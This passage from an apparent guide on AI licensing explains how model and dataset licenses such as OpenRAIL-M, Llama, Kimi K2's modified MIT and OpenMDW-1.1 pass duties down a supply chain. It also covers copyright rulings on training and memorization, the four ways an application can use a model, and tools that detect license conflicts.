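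The standard OpenRAIL-M text for models requires anyone who distributes a model to pass on its use restrictions, and it counts offering the model as a hosted service as distribution. The distributor must include the restrictions in the agreement that governs the model's use (for a website, the terms of service), tell recipients about them and supply a copy of the license. People who modify the model can add terms or use a different license, as long as the restrictions remain. An MIT or Apache-2.0 license on the modified model doesn't meet this condition, because neither contains any use restrictions.

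OpenRAIL-M's definition of a derivative also covers distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, often on the other model's answers. The definition includes any model made by transferring patterns from the original's weights or outputs in order to make the new model perform similarly, and it lists synthetic training data as one method. If someone generates thousands of shop conversations with an OpenRAIL model and trains a small chatbot to answer the same way, the chatbot must carry the license's restrictions. A spam filter trained on the same conversations probably falls outside the definition, because it isn't meant to perform like the original model.

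The restrictions cover the model and its derivatives. ShopChat's developer can therefore keep the application's own code under MIT and state that the model has other terms. McDuff and colleagues expect that a product combining models under several responsible AI licenses will usually have to follow the strictest set of restrictions.

A model's license can also impose use restrictions even when the training data had none. BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, trained its SantaCoder model on permissively licensed code from The Stack, a dataset it had collected from GitHub. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that BigCode released SantaCoder under an OpenRAIL license that forbids uses such as generating malware.

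The Stack also has its own terms. Anyone who downloads it must follow the original license of each piece of code, including any attribution clause, and must keep their copy updated to the latest usable version. BigCode removes code from new versions when its developers ask. Anyone who hosts a copy must make its users agree to the same terms. A mirror of The Stack labeled only "MIT" would omit these duties, even though every file came from a permissively licensed repository.

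### Llama community licenses

Meta has changed its Llama license several times. The terms below are from Llama 3.1 (July 2024) unless otherwise noted. Llama 4 (April 2025) kept the same basic structure.

Anyone who distributes a Llama model or a derivative, or offers a product or service containing one, must provide a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Distributed copies must also include Meta's short attribution notice. If a distributed model was created or improved using Llama, its name must begin with "Llama". Publishing a fine-tuned Llama model as "shop-helper" under Apache-2.0 therefore breaks the naming rule and mislabels the license.

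Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users need a separate license to use Llama, which Meta can refuse. This threshold dates back to Llama 2. It counts users across all products of the company and its affiliates in the month before Meta released the model version, so a startup that passes 700 million users afterward doesn't need the separate license for that version. Very few companies are that large, but MIT and Apache-2.0 grant the same rights to everyone, so a model with this restriction can't accurately be labeled with either license.

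The Llama license includes an acceptable-use policy that works much like OpenRAIL's restrictions. It forbids illegal activity and military use, among other things, and requires developers to tell users about known dangers of their AI system. The license links to the policy, so developers should save a copy of both. For Llama 4, the policy also withholds the license from companies based in the European Union and individuals living there, though they may still use products that others build with the model. A developer in Paris who saw an MIT label on a Llama 4 derivative could wrongly conclude that they were allowed to modify it.

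Meta's terms for outputs have changed the most. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses banned using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 license dropped that ban and extended the naming rule to models trained on Llama's outputs, which must have names beginning with "Llama" if they are distributed. A dataset generated with Llama 3 in May 2024 therefore came with different terms from one generated with Llama 3.1 that August, even if both have the same label today.

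### MIT with an added condition

Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 under a "Modified MIT License". This is the ordinary MIT license plus one sentence, which covers commercial products and services that use the model or a derivative. Those with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" in their interface.

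Unlike Meta's threshold, Kimi K2's has no fixed date, so a growing product can cross it years later. It also applies to derivatives. If someone fine-tunes Kimi K2 and releases the result under the standard MIT text, a large company that relies on that label won't know about the display requirement. A dispute over the coding tool Cursor, which used a Kimi model, later drew attention to this clause.

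License scanners may miss the problem. ScanCode's LicenseDB lists the license separately, as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, so the tool can tell it apart from plain MIT. But the entry's category is "Permissive", so a company that automatically approves everything in that category would approve this license too. The category is defensible for a small project, which has only the usual notice duties. A company near either threshold is safer following RedMonk and not treating the license as MIT.

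Licenses called "Modified MIT" can also have different terms. In December 2025, the French company Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model, under a "Modified MIT" license that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A large company can use Kimi K2 under its "Modified MIT" license if it displays the model's name, but needs a separate agreement to use Devstral 2.

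### Data generated by a proprietary model

Many datasets contain answers from a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The provider usually lets customers keep and use these answers but may forbid using them to develop competing models, as OpenAI does.

A provider's restriction on the use of model output is part of its contract with the customer. It applies when the customer uses the output, whether or not they publish anything. The contract usually doesn't require the customer to attach a notice to the output, so the restriction is easy to lose track of once someone uploads the output as a dataset. For example, UltraFeedback's MIT label contains no reference to the GPT-4 output in the dataset or to OpenAI's terms.

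Someone who downloads the dataset may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. Even if they have their own OpenAI account, the restriction arguably covers only the output they generated themselves. They are in a better position than someone who downloads a copyrighted dataset from a person who had no right to share it, because copyright applies even to people who never agreed to it. The person who generated the data faces more legal risk because they accepted the terms.

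It can also be hard to tell which models compete. A general chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers clearly might compete with OpenAI. ShopChat's model answers questions about deliveries and returns, which seems much further from OpenAI's business, although OpenAI sells models to companies that answer such questions. The record for a synthetic dataset should therefore include the model that generated it, the date, whose account was used, and a copy of the terms in force at the time.

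### Licenses of the main model families

The large developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) have been moving toward simpler licenses at different speeds. These are the licenses of some recent releases, and of earlier ones where the terms have changed.

| Family | Release and date | License |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 4, April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License |
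| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 3, March 2025 | Google's own terms, with a list of prohibited uses |
| | Gemma 4, April 2026 | Apache-2.0 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | Alibaba's own license, with a threshold of 100 million monthly users |
| | Qwen3, April 2025 | Apache-2.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek's own license, with use restrictions |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | MIT |
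| Mistral | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Apache-2.0 |
| | Devstral 2, December 2025 | Modified MIT, with a revenue limit |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Nemotron 3 Ultra, listed in August 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 |

A new license on a model's latest version doesn't automatically change the terms of older versions. A model fine-tuned from Gemma 3 remains under Google's earlier terms even though Gemma 4 is under Apache-2.0. The earlier terms also count a model distilled from Gemma as a derivative, and OpenRAIL-M treats distilled models the same way. Model cards often give only the family's name, so a developer may have to ask whoever fine-tuned the model which version they used.

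### OpenMDW-1.1

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, published OpenMDW-1.1 on May 28, 2026. It is a permissive license for a whole model release, including the architecture, weights, data, documentation and code. It covers whatever the publisher releases under it, so one release might include the training data and another only the weights.

The license allows recipients to deal in these materials without restriction and explicitly covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. The permission applies whichever of these rights turns out to protect model weights, which avoids some of the awkwardness of applying a software license to them. People who distribute any part must keep the license text and any applicable notices of copyright or origin. Unlike Apache-2.0, the license doesn't require them to mark changes or maintain a NOTICE file. It also states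 that it places no restrictions on outputs, so people can train other models on them.

NVIDIA announced in May that future releases in four of its model families would use the OpenMDW license. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the license's website, counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by August 31, including 30 from NVIDIA and counting releases under the earlier version 1.0. The post also found that the metadata for OpenSeek-Small-v1, a model from a Beijing research institute, had at times named a different license from the one in its LICENSE file.

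In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to approve version 1.1. In *For Approval*, a thread on the OSI's mailing list, the lawyer Chestek (2026) objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model. Nobody can clear the rights in training data that the publisher hasn't disclosed. Chestek fears that a publisher facing a lawsuit could treat a user's failure to clear these rights as a breach and cancel the user's license, and that the user might then lose their whole business.

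The paragraph is among the disclaimers, and the more natural reading is that the publisher won't do this work for the user. But the permission is "subject to your compliance with this agreement", which gives Chestek's reading some support. Chestek also points out that the license already disclaims warranties and liability, so the publisher would lose little by removing the paragraph.

The termination clause is also disputed. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses all rights under the license, unless they are responding to a similar lawsuit against them. Apache-2.0's termination clause covers only patents. One participant in *For Approval* argued that the clause makes it harder for people who believe that weights contain copies of their work to sue AI developers. A defender of the clause replied that such people would hardly want to keep using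 a model that infringes their own copyright.

If a license clause ends a licensee's rights to a model when they sue, an individual author can switch to another model. Switching is harder for a publisher that discovers its articles in a model after building a product on it, since it would have to replace the model before suing. The clause ends only the rights granted under that agreement, so the publisher could keep using unrelated models.

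If the fine-tuner relabeled ShopChat with OpenMDW, users would get clear permission for the fine-tuner's own work, including any rights in the weights. This would not fully solve the problem in ShopChat's record, because the base model's restrictions would remain, as would the NC license on the conversations and the rights of the people who wrote the forum posts.

### Should a license restrict use?

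McDuff and colleagues favor use restrictions mainly because AI is developing faster than legislation and because a model's developer may know about a danger that a general law would miss. A translation model that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for reading a menu but dangerous for translating medical documents, and its license can allow the first use and prohibit the second. The researchers also interviewed four developers who had chosen responsible AI licenses. These developers wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and restrictions gave them an option between releasing a model without limits and not releasing it at all.

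The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source excludes such licenses because it forbids discrimination against any field of use. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, called RAIL licenses unethical in April 2026. According to the summary reposted by wxie (2026) in *RAIL*, the foundation considers any license that denies users their freedom unethical, and says that people who want software to reduce social injustice should oppose restrictions on its use. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* also reports the foundation's complaint that the licenses leave out necessary requirements.

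Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who is open to licenses with use rules, wonders in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) whether the license was meant to stop unethical uses or mainly to express concern about them. A fraudster is unlikely to read it, while a careful company may avoid a model because it can't tell whether an automated refund counts as a forbidden decision. But use rules give the owner grounds to act against a misuser it can identify and locate, which an MIT license doesn't. How useful that is depends on whether owners are willing to enforce their terms and whether courts would back them.

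RedMonk considers OpenRAIL close to permissive licenses in spirit, though not in the OSI's sense. That may be fair for a company that only wants to answer customers' questions. But license labels should still distinguish OpenRAIL from MIT, because MIT permits the uses that OpenRAIL forbids.

### The terms side by side

In the last column, "separate" means that the component keeps its own license and the application's MIT or Apache-2.0 label clearly excludes it.

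| License or terms | What triggers the duty | What must be passed on | Fit with an MIT or Apache-2.0 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Sharing the material publicly | Credit, notices, license link and a statement of changes | Good if separate and credited |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Sharing an adaptation, in addition to the CC BY duties | The same or a compatible license | Good if separate; an adaptation can't be relicensed under either |
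| CC BY-NC 4.0 | Any use that needs copyright permission | The CC BY duties; the NC limit stays on the material | Conflicts with the promise of commercial use, even if separate, when the product needs the material |
| GPL version 3 | Giving others a copy | The GPL for the whole work, with source code | Poor if combined into one program; good if truly separate |
| AGPL version 3 | As for the GPL, plus offering a modified version over a network | As for the GPL, plus an offer of source code to network users | As for the GPL, with an added duty for hosted services |
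| OpenRAIL-M | Use, for the restrictions; distribution or hosting, for passing them on | Use restrictions, license copy and notices | Possible if separate; the model and models distilled from it can't be under either |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Use, for the use policy; distributing the model or offering a product that contains it, for the rest | License copy, "Built with Llama" and the naming rule | Possible if separate; conflicts with the promise of any use by anyone |
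| Kimi K2's modified MIT | Commercial use above either threshold | MIT notices in every copy; "Kimi K2" in the interface above the threshold | Good for small products if the extra clause stays with the model |
| A provider's output terms | The customer's use of the output | Usually nothing, so the label may not show the limit | Uncertain for a model trained on the output |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Distributing any part of the materials | License text and notices of copyright and origin | Good if separate; upstream restrictions remain |

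## When a dataset's or model's terms bind what is built on it

A license gives permission on conditions, so its conditions matter only to someone who needs the permission. If the law already allows a company to train on a dataset, the dataset's non-commercial term does not restrict that training unless the company also agreed to the term in a contract.

In ShopChat's chain, the link from datasets to model and the link from model to application have to be considered separately. The fine-tuner copied two datasets for training, but the finished weights may contain almost none of their text. The application, however, runs the entire model. Jewitt and colleagues also separate the two links. In their view, training on a dataset raises a fair use question that courts decide case by case. They consider the law more settled when someone distributes a model with an application, because the model then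 works like any other software dependency.

### Training and fair use in the United States

To train a model, people usually copy material into a dataset, reformat it and process it. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal website, explains that this is generally illegal without a license unless a copyright exception applies. In the United States, that exception is fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. A use with a new purpose or character, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair.

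Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books, so the ruling doesn't cover that. The parties later settled, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the decision.

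Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He expected other authors to do better, since a model can flood a market with competing works. He also wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling.

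Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) gave the Third Circuit's decision against ROSS, an AI developer, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on September 29. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the Third Circuit is the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. ROSS had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with four to six passages of varying relevance. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service.

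The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The tool showed users only passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright, and never the headnotes. The appeals court still held that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

The court noted that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, so how far the decision extends to language models is open to argument. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision is a bad sign for generative AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when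 there are very few ways to express the idea. Trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must follow the decision. The usual deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review it is in late December 2026.

For ShopChat, a lot depends on who published the customer-service conversations. If the publisher sells its own customer-service chatbot, the fine-tuner's position looks uncomfortably like ROSS's. The forum posts are probably easier to defend, because a chatbot for small shops is unlikely to draw people away from the forum. But the fine-tuner would still have to explain how they got the posts, because Alsup's ruling shows that a court may treat acquiring a copy separately from training on it.

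If the owner of a non-commercial dataset also sells commercial licenses, anyone who trains on it for free has cost the owner a possible sale. Judges disagree about whether that loss counts. The trial judge in the ROSS case considered the potential market for AI training data. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licenses, reasoning that counting them would assume the right in dispute.

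Even if training on a dataset is fair use, other uses of it, such as sharing copies, may not be. Whoever copied the forum posts and uploaded them to Hugging Face would need a separate defense for sharing them, as would a developer who includes the training data in ShopChat's repository so that others can reproduce the model.

### Text and data mining in Europe

The European Union has no general fair use rule, but Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining, which means automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. They must have lawful access to the works, and the owner must not have expressly reserved the right to mine them. For works online, owners can reserve this right in a form that software can read. They can't opt out of a separate exception for research organizations.

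A Creative Commons NC label alone probably doesn't reserve the right to mine a dataset commercially in Europe. The license leaves legal exceptions untouched, so a dataset owner who objects to such mining should say so separately. Anyone checking a dataset should look for that objection in the site's terms and in its robots.txt file, which gives instructions to web crawlers.

The EU's top court hasn't yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers the training of language models. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), who advises the court, addressed the question on November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. A Hungarian publisher claimed that Google had used its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles and advised the judges not to answer the training questions, according to the press release *Conclusiones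 del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Szpunar nevertheless concluded that the mining exception generally permits training.

Szpunar's opinion favors developers, but it is a weak basis for a business decision. It doesn't bind the court, the judges may follow his recommendation to skip the training questions, and he called some of his views on hypothetical points provisional. English law is stricter because its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research.

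Under Creative Commons' guidance, a dataset's license conditions matter only where no copyright exception covers the training. An NC term might therefore not matter to a company training a commercial model in the United States, but could rule out the same training in England. The duties in BY and BY-SA licenses start with public sharing, so a company that publishes a model trained on such data also needs to know whether the weights contain the work or count as an adaptation of it.

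### Whether the weights contain the data

It's hard to call a whole model an adaptation of each work in its training data. An adaptation, or derivative work in American law, recasts or transforms a particular original, as a translation does. In an earlier order in the *Kadrey* case, from 2023, Chhabria called it "nonsensical" to view Meta's models as adaptations of the authors' books. A stronger argument is that a model has memorized certain works so well that its weights contain copies of them.

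The Munich Regional Court accepted this argument on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form that people could reproduce, and held that this memorization was a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on equipment in Germany. The court said the mining exception can cover copies made to analyze data, but not copies that remain in the finished model. The case is on appeal at Munich's higher regional court.

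In July 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions by training on them, storing them in the model and offering the model to the public, and through the model's output. For the training in the United States, the court applied American law and rejected Suno's fair use defense.

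On November 4, 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the English High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its pictures. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing article (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but found that this model didn't store or reproduce any of Getty's works. It was not enough that Stability had made copies during training, according to the judgment quoted in Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*.

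The court didn't rule on the training itself because Getty had withdrawn that claim. The judge let Getty appeal the ruling on the model, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the Munich and London decisions as direct opposites. The courts disagreed about what model weights are, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, simple prompts had produced recognizable lyrics, while the London judge had no comparable finding that Stable Diffusion stored Getty's pictures. A court could agree with both results if it asked how easily someone can extract the original work from the model.

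In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts will find a copy of a work in a model only when the work is straightforward to extract, although they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in cases including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The prediction still seems sensible, because it explains why a model could contain a copy of a famous song but not of an obscure blog post that appeared once in the same training data.

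For ShopChat's developer, whether the weights contain protected text matters more than whether the fine-tuner was allowed to train. If the fine-tuner broke the NC license during training, the fine-tuner made the unlawful copies, not the developer who later downloads the model. But if the weights contain protected text, the developer has a copyright problem too, because downloading or shipping the weights would copy that text again. In that case, the NC term on the conversations would also cover the copy inside the model.

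A developer can partly test whether a model reproduces its training data by giving it the opening lines of several hundred training conversations and comparing its continuations with the originals. Long exact matches are a warning sign, especially if the text is distinctive. A match on "Thank you for contacting customer service" doesn't matter, because copyright doesn't protect such a common phrase. Models memorize repeated text most readily, so fine-tuning for many rounds on a small dataset increases the risk. Finding no long matches suggests a lower risk but doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might produce one.

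Jewitt and colleagues found trained models that lack their datasets' notices, but this doesn't necessarily violate a license. If a model contains no substantial portion of an MIT-licensed dataset, the fine-tuner can leave out the dataset's notice. Including it is still good practice and helps people trace the data.

### Four ways an application can use a model

An application's relationship to its model is easier to work out, because the application clearly uses the model. The duties depend mainly on who gives a copy to whom. This table shows what four common licenses require of the application's developer or whoever publishes the fine-tuned model.

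| Arrangement | MIT | Apache-2.0 | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 3.1 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code downloads the weights at run time | No notice duty | No notice duty | Follow the use restrictions and require users to follow them | Follow the use policy; "Built with Llama" is the safer choice |
| Weights shipped in the package | Copyright notice and license text | License text, existing notices and any NOTICE credits | Restrictions in the user agreement, license copy and notices | Use policy, license copy, Meta's notice and "Built with Llama" |
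| Fine-tuned model redistributed | Same as for shipped weights | Same, plus a notice in each changed file | Same, plus a notice of changes; other terms may differ | Same, plus a name beginning with "Llama" |
| Model offered only as a hosted service | No notice duty | No notice duty | Restrictions in the terms of service, plus license copy | Use policy, license copy and "Built with Llama" |

ShopChat downloads its model at run time, so each shop gets its copy from Hugging Face and its license from the model's owner. If the model came from one of Meta's own Llama repositories, each shop would also have to accept Meta's terms before the download started. A fine-tuned copy that someone else uploaded may not require this step.

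OpenRAIL-M also obliges licensees to require all of their users who use the model to comply with its restrictions. It isn't clear that a shop running ShopChat is the developer's "user" in this sense, but a short statement of this requirement in the README is easy to add. The scope of the Llama license's display duty is also uncertain. It applies to anyone who offers a product that "contains" Llama, and a program that only names the model arguably doesn't contain it until it has downloaded the weights.

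**Shipping the weights.** A developer can become a distributor of a model by accident. Many developers publish their programs as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If the build process runs the program once, Hugging Face's library saves the model's weights in its cache folder, and the published image may contain a complete copy of the model. A developer who puts the weights on their own download server also becomes a distributor.

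**Redistributing a fine-tuned model.** The publisher of a fine-tuned model distributes an altered form of the base model's weights, so the base model's license still applies to them. Whether the license covers adapters is less clear, because their publishers may never distribute any part of the base model. But OpenRAIL-M counts works based on the model as derivatives, and an adapter is useless without the model it was made for. It is safer to publish the adapter under the base model's terms, or at least with its restrictions. A program that loads both the adapter and the base model still needs to follow the base model's license.

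**Offering a hosted service.** People who use a hosted chatbot receive its answers but not the model's weights, so MIT and Apache-2.0 require nothing from the operator, even if the service is profitable. An operator who moves a model from an installer to a website no longer has to meet their notice requirements, but would still have most of the duties under OpenRAIL-M or a Llama license.

Hosting doesn't remove the risk from memorized works either. The Munich court found against Suno partly for offering the model to the public, even though users reached it only over the internet.

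### Why an MIT label on the code can be accurate

In the first arrangement, the MIT license covers only the application code, which contains no part of the weights. Someone could replace the model's name in that code with the name of an unrestricted model and exercise every right the MIT license grants.

The argument is weaker if the program works with only one model. A shop that downloads ShopChat wants a working chatbot, and it isn't free to use the chatbot for a purpose the model's license forbids. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of mismatch as a conflict, which makes sense from the shop's point of view. But the developer hasn't given away any right in the model unless the label appears to include the model. The developer can avoid that impression by adding one sentence: "The MIT license covers the code in this repository; the model has its own license, linked here."

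An MIT label alone is harder to defend in the other three arrangements. A LICENSE file at the top of an installer's folder normally covers everything in the folder unless another file sets different terms. A fine-tuned model's license label clearly refers to the model. People may assume that a hosted service's MIT-licensed repository means the whole website is under MIT, when the operator's terms of service control how they can use it.

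### Are the weights protected at all?

All these duties depend on the model's maker having rights to license. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that American law probably gives model makers very few such rights.

Their argument starts from doubt about whether copyright covers weights, which they see as a functional procedure. A license depends on rights in the thing it covers, so they argue that an open-source or copyleft license on unprotected weights becomes "relatively meaningless".

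A contract could replace the license, but it doesn't bind strangers who find a model's output online. Under a doctrine called preemption, federal copyright law can also override a state-law contract claim that enforces much the same rights as copyright. Henderson and Lemley think preemption is more likely to defeat terms that ban competing models than terms that ban harmful uses.

They also point to the makers' own conduct. As of late 2024, they found, companies had suspended some users' accounts, but no model maker had sued for money or a court order to enforce its terms. People use Stable Diffusion to create sexual images of others without consent, and its license forbids some of these uses. Yet it was San Francisco's city attorney, not the model's makers, who sued operators of websites that offered such images.

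This last point is the weakest. A company may decide not to sue because a case would be expensive, it can't identify the users or it doesn't want publicity. Henderson and Lemley reply that large AI companies can afford lawyers, which is true but doesn't show what a court would have decided.

Model makers also have a case for copyright in weights. American law protects compiled programs even though software produces them from a programmer's code, and model makers could argue that training similarly produces weights from their code and choice of data. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates the programmer's own instructions, whereas training finds patterns that nobody wrote down, often in other people's work. The maker's choices probably give it a copyright in the training code and perhaps in the selection of data, but not necessarily in the weights.

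The contract argument is stronger than the paper's title suggests, at least against someone who clicked "I accept". In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. The buyer had agreed to the ban, and other people remained free to collect the same listings. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court rejected a contract claim by a lyrics website that didn't own the lyrics, because the claim was too close to a copyright claim.

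A promise not to use a model for surveillance looks safer under both decisions than a promise not to copy it. Copyright owners have no general right to control what people do with a work once they have it, so the surveillance promise doesn't just duplicate copyright. This fits Henderson and Lemley's ranking, which places rules on responsible use above rules against competition. On balance, their argument is persuasive for strangers who never saw the terms, but less so for a company that accepted them when it downloaded the model.

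ShopChat's developer is closer to being a stranger. The fine-tuner got the base model under its maker's terms and may have formally accepted them. The developer then downloaded the fine-tuned model under an Apache-2.0 label and never saw those terms. The two legal theories give the developer very different positions:

- If copyright protects the weights, the developer has no valid permission for the base model's part of them, because the fine-tuner couldn't grant it.
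- If only a contract protects them, the fine-tuner may have broken a promise, but the developer made none. The base model's maker would have to find another claim.

One such claim is interference with a contract, which Thomson Reuters also brought against ROSS. It applies to someone who causes another person to break an agreement. A developer who found the model after the breach would have a good defense, but a company that hired the fine-tuner knowing the base model's terms might not.

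The same doubts affect permissive licenses. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, nobody needs MIT or Apache-2.0 to copy them, and a model with no license would be free to use. Relying on this is too risky, because model releases usually include code and documentation, which copyright does protect, and other countries may treat weights differently. A model can also contain memorized works, so a developer could infringe a songwriter's rights even if the model's maker has no copyright in the weights.

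Until a court decides whether a dataset's or model's terms bind what is built on it, complying with a notice duty or use restriction costs less than litigating the question. The uncertainty is more useful as a fallback argument for a developer who discovers too late that someone upstream listed the wrong license.

### Working out which terms apply

The following questions go through the chain in order, starting with the datasets. The questions about models apply separately to every base model, adapter and fine-tuned model in the record.

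1. **Did you or anyone you hired agree to terms to get the data?** If so, follow them or get legal advice, even if copyright law would permit the use.
2. **Who trained the model, and where?** If someone else did, their training copies are mainly their problem, so go to question 4. If you did, find out which country's law applies.
3. **Does an exception cover the training?** In the United States, consider how you got the data and whether the model competes with its source. In the European Union, check for lawful access and for a statement reserving mining rights. If an exception clearly applies, the license's conditions don't restrict the training. If the answer is doubtful, stay within the license, which for NC data means no commercial training.
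4. **Are you sharing any of the data itself?** If so, its license applies to that copy in full, whatever you decided about training.
5. **Can you get recognizable training data back out of the model?** If you can, treat the weights as containing a copy and apply the data's license to them.
6. **Who gives the model to your users?** Choose the matching arrangement from the table. Check installers and container images for weights that you didn't mean to include.
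7. **Do any terms restrict use?** These can apply even if you never distribute the model. If you accepted them, assume that they bind you. If you didn't, plan as though copyright protects the weights and note in the record that this is uncertain.
8. **What does your own license label appear to cover?** If it covers only your code, say so next to the label and link to the model's license. If it also covers the model, compare the rights it grants with the upstream terms that survived the earlier questions.

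## Testing a supply chain for license conflicts

After listing the components and their terms, ShopChat's developer can compare the licenses. Researchers have built tools that do this automatically, but their results vary widely. For an MIT application that loads an Apache-2.0 model, one tool reports a license conflict and another reports none. One team applied three sets of rules to links between models and GitHub repositories and found conflicts in 35.5%, 3.2% and 1.1% of the links. Most of the difference comes from what each set of rules counts as a conflict.

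### Comparing licenses term by term

Wang and colleagues' tool, LiAgent, takes its rules from *LiDetector* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an older tool for ordinary software. *LiDetector* describes each license using 23 terms. Eleven are rights, such as distributing the software, selling it or using contributors' patents. Twelve are obligations, such as including the copyright notice, stating changes or disclosing source code. For each license, *LiDetector* marks every term as *can*, *cannot* or *must*.

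LiAgent compares each component's marks with those of the component directly upstream. It finds a conflict if the downstream license is less strict on any term.

| Downstream mark | Upstream *can* | Upstream *cannot* | Upstream *must* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *can* | Compatible | Conflict | Conflict |
| *cannot* | Compatible | Compatible | Conflict |
| *must* | Compatible | Conflict | Compatible |

A dataset license that forbids commercial use conflicts with a model license that allows it, because the upstream mark is *cannot* and the downstream mark is *can*. A dataset license that requires credit also conflicts with a model license that merely permits it, because someone who follows only the model's license could leave the credit out.

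Most licenses omit some of the 23 terms, so the defaults matter a lot. An omitted right counts as *cannot*, and an omitted obligation counts as *can*. Each default makes sense by itself, since copyright law reserves rights that the owner hasn't granted, and people don't owe duties that the license doesn't impose. But if one license mentions more rights and more obligations than another, the two will conflict whichever is upstream.

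Some permissions come with conditions, such as "you can modify if you state changes". LiDetector tests these twice, first assuming the user meets the condition and then assuming they don't. When it compares a project's license with a component's, it counts a failure in either case as a conflict.

The two tools handle missing licenses differently. Xu and colleagues treat an unlicensed project as having the strictest possible license, because its owner has reserved all rights. They therefore consider it compatible with every component. Wang and colleagues count an unlicensed project that loads an Apache-2.0 model as a conflict. Applying the table literally does give that result, because a missing license imposes no obligations and so gets *can* where Apache-2.0 has *must*.

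None of the 23 terms covers a ban on particular purposes, such as surveillance or medical advice. Wang and colleagues accept that the terms may not capture every detail of AI-specific licenses. This gap is serious for OpenRAIL licenses because their main feature is a list of banned uses. LiAgent may still flag an MIT application that loads an OpenRAIL model, but the reason could be that OpenRAIL, like Apache-2.0, requires people to state their changes.

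### Looking for a duty that meets a prohibition

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict more narrowly. It divides license terms into permissions, duties and prohibitions, and two licenses conflict if one imposes a duty that the other prohibits. For example, if a model's license requires people to share source code and the application's license forbids it, nobody can comply with both.

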